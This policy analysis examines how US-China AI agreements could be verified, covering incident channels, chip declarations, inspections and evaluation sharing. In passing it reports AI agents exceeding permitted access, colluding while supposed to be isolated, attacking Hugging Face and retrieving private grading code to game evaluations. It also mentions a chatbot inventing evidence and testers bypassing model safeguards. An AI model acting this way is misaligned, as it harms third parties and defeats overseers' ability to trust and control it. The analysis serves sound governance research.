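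Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On 25 September, Kelly and colleagues wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but the White House announced one that night.

### Two versions of the agreement

Each government published its own text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them together:

| | White House | Chinese government |
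|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed to establish it |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI". This probably makes no practical difference, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Still, the governments have published conflicting accounts of the name they agreed on, and defining an incident will be much harder than choosing a name.

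Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline or requires either government to report anything, so a government that never used the channel would not be breaking the agreement as published. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what kind of notice each side would give.

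American officials also wanted to limit how far the dialogue could go. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that it must not drift towards global governance and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control".

### What remained open in November

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent thought each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel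 or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese readout, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The readout does not mention the dialogue or the channel. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). On 24 November a commentary in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month.

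Bessent announced one result from Shenzhen, that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese readout mentions no agreement on military use. If China never confirms it, the United States will have trouble treating later Chinese conduct as a breach.

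### How a channel could work

The most detailed proposal is by Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They recommend a permanent body with four functions:

1. Agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. Routinely share information on risks, incidents and domestic rules.
3. Set procedures for notifying each other of incidents.
4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

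A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups on military and non-military matters, with technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The two governments would introduce these parts in phases. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI incidents in the physical world, presumably including any like the near-boarding of the Chinese ship.

The notification procedures would need at least five rules. The last column of this table gives an example of each, to show how specific the rules would have to be before anyone could judge compliance:

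| Rule | Public position by 17 November | Example of a usable rule |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | "Serious" incidents; the US proposal covered national security threats | An AI system enters computers that its operator had no permission to use |
| Who reports | Either side, about its own models; staffing not stated | A named office in the country where the developer is based |
| Deadline | "Prompt" | 24 hours after the government learns of the incident |
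| Content | Not stated | Time, systems affected, and whether the AI is still active |
| Follow-up | Not stated | A written report within 30 days, then a joint review |

The definition of an incident is the hardest of these to settle. Huxiu cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 362 AI incidents in all of 2025, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, which recorded 306 cases of AI escaping control in July 2026 alone. Some of the difference may reflect a real increase, but the two organisations were also counting different things. A definition broad enough to include every minor case would make the important reports harder to notice.

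The alternative is to report only serious threats, but someone must then decide what is serious. According to Huxiu, the two sides disagree about who would decide and whether one government could set the threshold alone. China wants equal treatment. If each government judged its own cases, it could defend any failure to report by saying it had not considered the incident serious, which would repeat the problem of the vague gates in Gaza.

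The rule on who reports has gaps too. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal (ChinaTechNews). Neither published text covers whether the United States should tell China about an American system that harmed only a third country. Responsibility for reporting is even less clear when anyone can download a model, because someone abroad may be running it without the developer's knowledge.

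A deadline that starts when the government learns of an incident gives it an incentive not to ask its companies questions, since it could then avoid reporting. Each country would need its own law requiring developers to tell the government about incidents quickly. If a government passed such a law and later reported no incidents, the other country would have more reason to believe there were none to report.

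### The maritime talks and the unanswered calls

Godek and Elmgren base their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. They conclude that the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some benefit.

The record in crises is much worse. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to get anyone senior in Beijing to take their calls. In August 2022 China cancelled the maritime talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's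 defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

These refusals are limited evidence of China's intentions. A government may refuse a call as a protest, or because no official dares to speak before the leadership has chosen a position. Neither reason implies that it is planning an attack or hiding something. The maritime record does suggest that a channel is unreliable if it depends on a senior politician answering the phone when relations are at their worst.

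An AI channel could avoid some of this by using written messages between two offices that are staffed all day. The offices could exchange weekly test messages and acknowledge each one within an hour. If one office failed to acknowledge a real alert, the other would know the cause was probably a decision or a serious breakdown, not confusion about whom to contact. This routine would also give officials the practice that Kelly and colleagues want them to have before the first crisis.

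It would not stop either government from suspending the channel to punish the other. That risk is higher because trade officials handled the September agreement and the countries' tariff truce is short. Godek and Elmgren's narrow, technical body might be easier to protect from a tariff dispute, although narrow scope did not protect the maritime talks in 2022.

### When silence is informative

A government that sends no reports may have had no incidents, or it may have hidden them. Its rival can tell which only if it can learn of incidents in some other way, such as from victims abroad, security researchers, journalists, leaks or spies.

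Suppose the rival has an independent 30% chance of discovering each incident a state hides. If the state hides five, the chance that the rival misses all of them is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the state has about an 83% chance of being caught at least once.

The rival can also learn something when it finds nothing. Suppose again that prior trust is 0.40, that trustworthy states report every incident and that exploitative states hide the number shown:

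| Incidents an exploitative state hides | Chance the rival finds at least one | Trust if the rival finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.80 |

If the rival could not detect incidents, finding nothing would leave trust at 0.40 no matter how many had occurred. Improving detection would therefore strengthen the test as much as improving the channel.

The 83% figure is probably too high for real cases. Discoveries are unlikely to be independent, because a rival with a source inside one laboratory may learn of every incident there and none anywhere else. An exploitative state would also choose what to hide. It could report four embarrassing but harmless incidents, which would look like good faith, and conceal a fifth that revealed a dangerous new capability. Its chance of being caught would then be at most 30%, and probably less, since governments guard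 their most important secrets best.

An honest government can appear to be cheating because it can report only what its companies tell it. Suppose it learns of 60% of incidents and reports all of those, while its rival discovers 30% of the incidents that go unreported. Each incident then has a 12% chance of going unreported and being discovered by the rival (0.4 × 0.3). Over five incidents, the rival would have a 47% chance of finding at least one unreported case.

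The rival should allow for this. If exploitative states hide all five incidents, discovering an unreported one should lower trust from 0.40 to about 0.27. A rival that assumed every omission was deliberate would lower it to zero. Godek and Elmgren's post-incident review could help because a government could show when it first heard from the company. If the government had known for weeks, the omission would be much stronger evidence of bad faith.

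A state that catches its rival hiding something may also have to keep quiet, because speaking up could expose a spy or a way into the rival's computers. The state would still consider the discovery when deciding about the next phase, but it could not easily justify that decision to its own public or give the rival a chance to explain.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, before the two governments had agreed to set up a channel, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Huxiu lists the break-in among the typical incidents of the year.

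If the channel had existed, an American report of the break-in would have been weak evidence of good faith. The break-in had a victim outside OpenAI that could report it, and METR published its findings within weeks. An exploitative government would have gained almost nothing by hiding what China would soon read anyway, so it would have reported the break-in as readily as a trustworthy government.

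A report on the first day could still have been useful. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that states could easily misinterpret AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. If hundreds of agents running on an American company's computers had attacked a Chinese network, China would have had to decide quickly whether the US government was behind it. A message from the US explaining that a test had gone wrong, and that the company was shutting the agents down, might have prevented retaliation.

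China would have had to decide whether to believe the message, because a government could launch an attack on purpose and call it an accident. It could have looked for evidence that is hard to fake in time, such as the attack stopping when the Americans promised it would, and the Americans handing over technical records that helped repair the damage.

A related incident would have made a better test. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The incident had no outside victim who could have noticed it. A government that promptly told its rival about something like this would be disclosing what it could probably have kept secret.

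Reporting the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship would have been even more revealing, because only Americans knew about it at first. To tell China before CNN reported it, the US government would have had to admit that its forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship on the basis of invented evidence. It is hard to imagine either government sending such a message, so the channel is far from being a strong test of good faith.

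### Exposing weaknesses and inviting blame

A government has most reason to withhold the reports that would reveal most about its intentions. A rival that receives a detailed report learns which system failed, how, and perhaps how to make it fail again. The rival may also learn how capable the reporting country's unreleased models are.

Some of the reasons not to report an accident apply to trustworthy and exploitative states alike. Both would be embarrassed by it, and both would want to fix the flaw before describing it. A report is evidence of good faith only when it requires a state to give up something it could use to cheat. For example, reporting that an experimental hacking system had escaped would alert the rival to a weapon that an exploitative state hoped to use later.

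The other deterrent to reporting is fear of blame. China has reason to expect that the United States would use an admission against it. In November Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead, and the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips the same week (AsiaOne). If China reported that one of its models had attacked a foreign network, the United States could cite the report to justify further restrictions. American companies also have reason to be cautious. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, according to the Los Angeles Times, and a company facing lawsuits may prefer to tell its government as little as possible.

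Each side may also suspect that the other's warnings are a trick. Before the summit, Trump called fears of AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, while Chinese state-backed media dismissed similar warnings from the head of the American company Anthropic as fearmongering meant to help the United States (ChinaTechNews). An official who holds either view might read an alarming incident report as an attempt to scare a competitor into slowing down.

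The two governments have shown that they can keep some disputes separate from the talks. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. China answered the accusation and still attended the New York meeting twelve days later. Greer had said that controls on chip exports to China were not on the agenda (Huxiu). But incident reporting would be much harder than attending a meeting, because it could require a government to volunteer evidence against its own companies.

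Negotiators could make reporting less risky by asking for less in the first notice. A government could state that an incident had happened, which kinds of systems were at risk and whether the danger had passed, without explaining how the model got in. The two sides could also agree not to cite a report as grounds for sanctions. Neither could be sure the other would keep that promise, but a government that broke it would probably receive no more useful reports.

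These protections involve the same trade-off as strict reciprocity. If reports are safer to make, each government will receive more of them and misread fewer accidents, but each report will reveal less about the sender's intentions. Making reports safe should take priority at first, because mistaken retaliation could do far more damage than a delay in learning whom to trust. Governments that want a stronger test of good faith could add a duty to report incidents inside laboratories, which outsiders rarely see, and give each other some way to check.

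## Declaring computing power

Governments can check claims about chips more easily than claims about incidents. The chips that train and run AI models are physical objects with serial numbers, and in large numbers they need buildings, electricity and cooling. Several proposals therefore start with declarations of computing power, or compute. Inspectors could check declared sites fairly well with existing methods, but it would be much harder to find a site that a government left out.

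### What a state would declare

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work towards AI far smarter than humans, has published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a detailed register in which each country would list every cluster of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

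The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. They could also declare each site's owner and power draw, so that rivals could compare the register with sales records and electricity data.

Some data centres already keep similar records. The United States requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres with special approval to receive controlled chips (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

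### Ownership before use

A declaration of ownership covers which chips a country has and where they are, while a declaration of use covers what the chips are doing, such as training a new model. Declaring use can expose trade secrets. Under the MIRI draft, for example, a developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to give inspectors supervised access to its code and data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts algorithms, user data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among the industry's most sensitive information.

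An inventory of chips reveals much less, partly because outsiders already know much of what it would contain. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. But it has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips. A declaration would therefore add more to what rivals know about where the chips are than about who owns them.

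Ownership also comes first because inspectors often need to know where chips are before they can check what the chips are doing, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They estimate that a register of chip owners and locations would take less than a year to set up. By contrast, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort.

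### Satellite images and electricity data

A government can use satellites to look for data centres without its rival's permission. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

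Heat and pollution can help show whether a large site is running. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite instrument to study the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis with about 770,000 AI chips. The instrument detected the plant's emissions as they rose far above the levels expected from its permit. Colossus 2 is the largest operating data centre in the United States, so this result is weak evidence that the method would work on small sites. The instrument does not cover China, so checking sites there would require a different one.

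Electricity records are harder to get because they require help from utilities. They can reveal a data centre by its high, steady demand. Researchers estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to examine individually. Some factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand, but a visit could identify most of them. A site that draws only 100 kilowatts would not stand out from millions of ordinary businesses. Utility records can also miss a site with its own power plant.

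### Chip sales and location checks

Chip sales are unusually easy to trace at the start of the supply chain because Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates trade data analysis as usable now and a chip registry as feasible in the near term.

The paper trail becomes less reliable after the first sale, because chips pass through server builders, distributors and many small resellers. Smugglers can forge documents and hide behind obscure companies. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate the effectiveness of document checks as low and consider them useful mainly against unsophisticated cheats.

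Engineers could also use the chips to check location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A cheat can delay the reply but not speed it up. However, a cheat who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device reply from the declared location.

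Estimates of when this method will be ready depend on who might try to defeat it. Avellar and Grunewald, who are mainly concerned with smuggling, think exporters could introduce it in about a year. Scher and Thiergart assume that the most capable governments would attack the system, and put secure on-chip checks at least two years away. In either case, the method can confirm only that declared chips have stayed where they should be, because a government would keep a hidden chip from responding.

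### Visiting the declared sites

Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register, much as American and Soviet teams checked missile lists in 1988. Cameras could then detect chips being removed. Scher and Thiergart write that countries could start these inspections immediately if they were willing to admit inspectors.

Inspectors who count machines can be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced equipment that had already gone to China with non-working replica servers bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of their hosts, look for tampered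 labels and test whether the machines work.

Inspectors do not need to visit every site. Suppose a country declares 200 sites and misdeclares 10 of them. If inspectors choose 20 at random, the chance that they miss all 10 is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34.

They therefore have about a 66% chance of visiting at least one misdeclared site. The result depends heavily on how many sites the country misdeclares:

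| Misdeclared sites out of 200 | Chance of finding one in 20 visits | Chance of finding one in 40 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 68% |
| 10 | 66% | 90% |

These figures hold only if inspectors always recognise a false declaration when they visit. If replica servers fooled them half the time, the 66% would fall to about 40%. Random visits are therefore good at exposing widespread cheating but poor at finding a single important violation.

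### Confirming what the chips are doing

The most intrusive checks concern use. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation if the others failed:

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a record of its activity for confidential analysis | Some versions exist, but not secure enough |
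| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Research |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers rerun some of the declared work | Research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Available |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Available |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Available |

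The three layers that rely on people are available now, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical layers could provide stronger evidence once engineers solve the remaining problems. One problem is that states would have to trust the devices even though a rival might have built in a hidden weakness.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, without putting devices inside the racks. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. This would help establish what the chips did, but inspectors would still need another way to judge whether the work was allowed.

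A simpler approach is to limit what the chips can do. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into small groups with slow connections between them, so that the chips could still run a finished model but could not efficiently train a large one together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code. This would go beyond a declaration, since the owner would lose some use of the chips.

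### Sites left off the list

Random inspections of declared sites provide no evidence about undeclared ones. Suppose again that prior trust is 0.40. If an exploitative state would misdeclare 10 of its 200 listed sites and a trustworthy one would misdeclare none, 20 clean visits raise trust to 0.66. If the exploitative state would instead describe all 200 accurately and build a secret site elsewhere, even 200 clean visits would leave trust at 0.40. Similarly, North Korea's frozen reactors provided no evidence about its enrichment programme.

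Sales records can show how many chips are missing. If manufacturers' records show that a country acquired 1.2 million chips and its declared sites hold 1.1 million, the country has to explain the other 100,000. Some may have broken or be waiting in warehouses. The MIRI draft would reduce such excuses by treating broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

Power data and satellite images can then help investigators decide where to look. If the missing 100,000 chips were H100s running in one place, the site would draw about 100 megawatts. Splitting them among 100 buildings would make each site much harder to spot, but it would involve more staff and so more potential whistleblowers.

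These methods work best together, but they leave a large margin of error. A 1% error in counting the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would be about 200,000 chips, enough for 20 hidden sites of 10,000 each. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that rivals cannot fully rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government actively hides it, though a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

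For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory and less on searching for secret buildings. But tracking new chips would not reveal those a state already had. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance and treats covert projects separately from the monitoring of declared chips.

Smaller computing sites are also becoming worrying. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, work that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 1,100 in two years. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000, but they often miss one with 1,100.

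### Registering the largest clusters first

Scher and colleagues set out a schedule for bringing clusters under monitoring by size. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The third column gives the time that a cluster at the bottom of each size range would need to reach that limit:

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Deadline after the treaty takes effect | Time needed to reach the training limit | Usefulness of satellite images |
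|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | High |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Some |
| More than 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | None |
| More than 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | None |

The deadlines closely match the training times of the smallest clusters in each range, so those clusters would have little or no time to finish a banned run before monitoring began. Larger clusters in each range would have more time. One with 9,000 H100-equivalents could reach the limit in about 1.3 days but would not need to be monitored until day 10. Owners would have to report to their own governments from the first day, but that would not reassure a rival that suspected the government itself.

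Governments can realistically meet the first deadline only if they have prepared for it, and under the draft they are expected to start tracking large clusters before the treaty takes effect. The main text also sets a stricter overall limit, requiring a register of all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days.

Starting with the largest clusters makes sense for safety, because they are the most dangerous and hold most of the chips. It is less useful for testing good faith, because a state would first declare the sites its rival could already see and would declare the sites it could most easily hide only at the end. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged schedule might give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

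### Smuggled chips and chips abroad

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Listing those chips would give the United States evidence of export control violations, and serial numbers could help investigators trace the sellers. The Chinese government might therefore leave them out even if it intended to honour a larger agreement. It might also not know about all of them, since private buyers have reason to keep quiet.

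An amnesty would make such omissions easier to interpret. The United States could promise not to use the declaration to prosecute anyone or tighten controls, provided that the chips had arrived before a fixed date. Without that date, the amnesty would encourage more smuggling. If the United States found smuggled chips missing from the list, China would no longer have its best excuse for leaving them out. Chips made in China would remain a problem, because American sales records do not cover them.

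The MIRI draft makes each country responsible for declaring the clusters in its own jurisdiction. If a Chinese company kept chips in a third country, the host would list them, but only if it had joined the agreement. If countries had to declare both the location and the owner, inspectors could compare the host's list with the owner's. Neither list would identify a customer who rented the chips over the internet. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the capacity that cloud companies provide to customers, but they class this as a new method that nobody yet uses to enforce export controls.

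### A list of targets

An accurate register of data centres would also help a military planner. The MIRI draft states that consolidated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary." It would permit countries to act against a state developing superintelligence, including by airstrikes as a last resort. A government that feared an attack might refuse to give locations even if it did not plan to cheat, as Iran may have done after the bombing of its nuclear sites.

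For the largest sites, this fear is a weak excuse, since a rival with satellites probably knows where they are. It is more reasonable for smaller sites and those that serve the armed forces. Negotiators could begin with the region and number of chips at these sites and leave exact addresses until later. Location checks based on reply times might suit this compromise, since they could reveal only a chip's general location, according to Scher and Thiergart. Withholding addresses would weaken the test, however, because inspectors could not visit the sites.

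### Unequal stocks of chips

Declaring computing power would demand different things of a state with many chips and a state with few. The United States probably has far more chips than China, and its largest data centres are mostly public knowledge. China would be giving its rival information that it wants. A surprisingly large Chinese total would suggest to the United States that its export controls were failing and needed tightening, while a small one would confirm that they were working. Either result could harm China, whether its government was trustworthy or exploitative, so neither a declaration nor a refusal would reveal much about its good faith.

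China would have more reason to worry about small errors. Suppose one state has 10 million chips and the other has 1 million. The first could hide 100,000 chips by misreporting 1% of its stock, while the second would have to misreport 10% to hide as many. Allowing both sides the same percentage error would therefore favour the state with more chips. A limit on the number of unexplained chips would be fairer, though harder for that state to meet.

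The United States could offer something in return for the more sensitive Chinese information. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how chips are used could replace some blanket bans on chip exports. The prospect of buying more chips would give China a strong reason to declare its existing ones, but, as with strict reciprocity, its compliance would then be weaker evidence of good faith.

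### How much a truthful declaration would reveal

Like other easy steps, a truthful list of well-known sites would be weak evidence of good faith, since even an exploitative state would gain little by omitting a building that its rival can photograph. Omitting a large site would be much stronger evidence of bad faith than omitting a small private cluster, which a government might not know about.

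A declaration becomes more informative when the rival secretly knows about some sites that are not public. Suppose a state has 20 such sites and its rival has discovered three at random. The state does not know which three. If prior trust is 0.40 and a trustworthy state would declare all 20, then seeing all three on the list would change trust as follows:

| Sites an exploitative state would hide | Chance that all three known sites are still on its list | Trust after seeing all three |
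|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.86 |

The rival should keep its own list of the declaring state's sites secret until it has received the declaration. If it complained about a missing site too early, the declaring state could add that site and still leave out the rest.

How well a declaration tests good faith therefore depends on how many chips a cheating state would need to hide. A declaration could be good evidence that a state was not hiding a large part of its computing power. It would be poor evidence that the state had not hidden a single project with 10,000 chips, unless sales records were accurate enough for the other side to notice the missing chips.

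## Sharing model evaluations

Developers find out what their AI models can do through evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities and behaviour. A count of a country's chips does not show this. An evaluation might measure how well a model can break into computers, or how often it explains how to make a weapon. Governments might mean four things by sharing evaluations. The exchange of testing practices that the United States expects to have with China requires the least of them and reveals the least about their intentions.

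### Four levels of sharing

| What a state shares | Main cost | What it could reveal about intentions | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Some tests teach dangerous skills | Very little | Try the methods on its own models |
| Test results | Embarrassment, and clues to how capable its models are | Something, if the results are unflattering | Repeat the tests, if it can get the model |
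| Joint testing of a public model | Staff time, and a view of how its experts work | A little, from how openly its team works | Both teams see the same results |
| Access to an unreleased model | Trade secrets, and perhaps military ones | The most | Question the model directly |

One example is a test of whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus. A government can share its method by explaining what it asks the model and how it scores the answers, or share its results by reporting how well a particular model did. In a joint test, experts from both countries question a model that anyone can use. The most revealing option is to let the other country's experts question a model months before its release.

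Governments can also use any of these exchanges to gather intelligence. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argue safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China could learn similar things about the United States, so a government's willingness to attend is poor evidence of good faith.

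### What the United States and China have planned

The American plan comes from a speech that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, he said the two countries "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release." This describes sharing methods, and he did not mention exchanging results, testing models together or giving access to unreleased ones.

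China's foreign ministry described the dialogue's purpose more broadly, as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits. A person involved in the talks on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September. The two sides had mainly stated their positions and concerns and left specific issues for November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that the logical next topic was what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

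Chinese experts have suggested going somewhat further. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) sees room for the two countries to bring their evaluation methods and expectations for pre-release testing closer together. Xiao, the deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, also proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao calls for "joint discussions on AI evaluation and safety testing". This comes close to proposing joint testing of dangerous capabilities, but such discussions could continue for years without leading to a joint test.

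Zhang Rui, writing in the Chinese business publication Yicai, gives a commercial reason to cooperate. Companies that sell in both countries may have to pass two unrelated sets of tests, so Zhang recommends making some testing methods compatible through international standards bodies. Both trustworthy and exploitative governments would want to save their companies money, so agreeing to this would reveal little about which kind a government is.

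### Who would run the tests?

The US and Chinese governments have both begun to organise testing at home. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. It also reports that a framework from the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, requires tests for extreme risks before release.

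It is less clear who could speak for each country. Asia Society finds that in both countries the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, while officials with authority lack expertise. No single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes mainly represents the country abroad, and in June 2025 did not appear to be set up to test models itself.

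China requires companies to register and test many models, but its early rules were mainly about controlling online information. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, says the country's rules for the most advanced models do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). If China shared few results on dangerous abilities, that might be because its government had few.

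### Joint tests so far

Friendly governments have already tested models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union, but without China. It soon ran three joint exercises:

| Exercise | Testers | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Led by the United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented facts, use of several languages |
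| Early 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | More than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, covering five kinds of harm |
| Mid-2025 | The same group | Several open and closed models | Whether AI agents leak data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks |

In the first exercise, small differences in method changed the scores. In the second, the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The organisers of the third mainly wanted to improve the testing of agents and put less weight on how the models performed.

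The American and British institutes went further in late 2024, when they tested two models before release. OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of their cybersecurity tasks, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The American team also tested the built-in safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got around them in most cases.

These exercises show that institutes can run tests across borders and learn from the differences. They provide almost no evidence about good faith between rivals, because the governments involved already trusted one another and shared secrets far more sensitive than model evaluations.

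A better precedent comes from the Cold War. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The two governments then agreed on detailed inspection rules and ratified the treaty in 1990. The joint measurements helped solve a technical problem that had held up ratification. They are weaker evidence that early steps reveal intentions, because Gorbachev was in power from the measurements through ratification and had already accepted much more intrusive inspections of missiles.

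Rival companies can also find joint testing difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026. The two companies work under the same government and do not have to worry about export controls on each other.

### Tests that teach the danger

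A good test for a dangerous ability can be a partial guide to acquiring it. To find out whether a model could help make a virus, testers have to identify the steps where an amateur would fail and write down what a correct answer looks like. A developer could also train a model against the test to raise its score.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, offers the rule of thumb that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. When exchanging technical details looks too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing.

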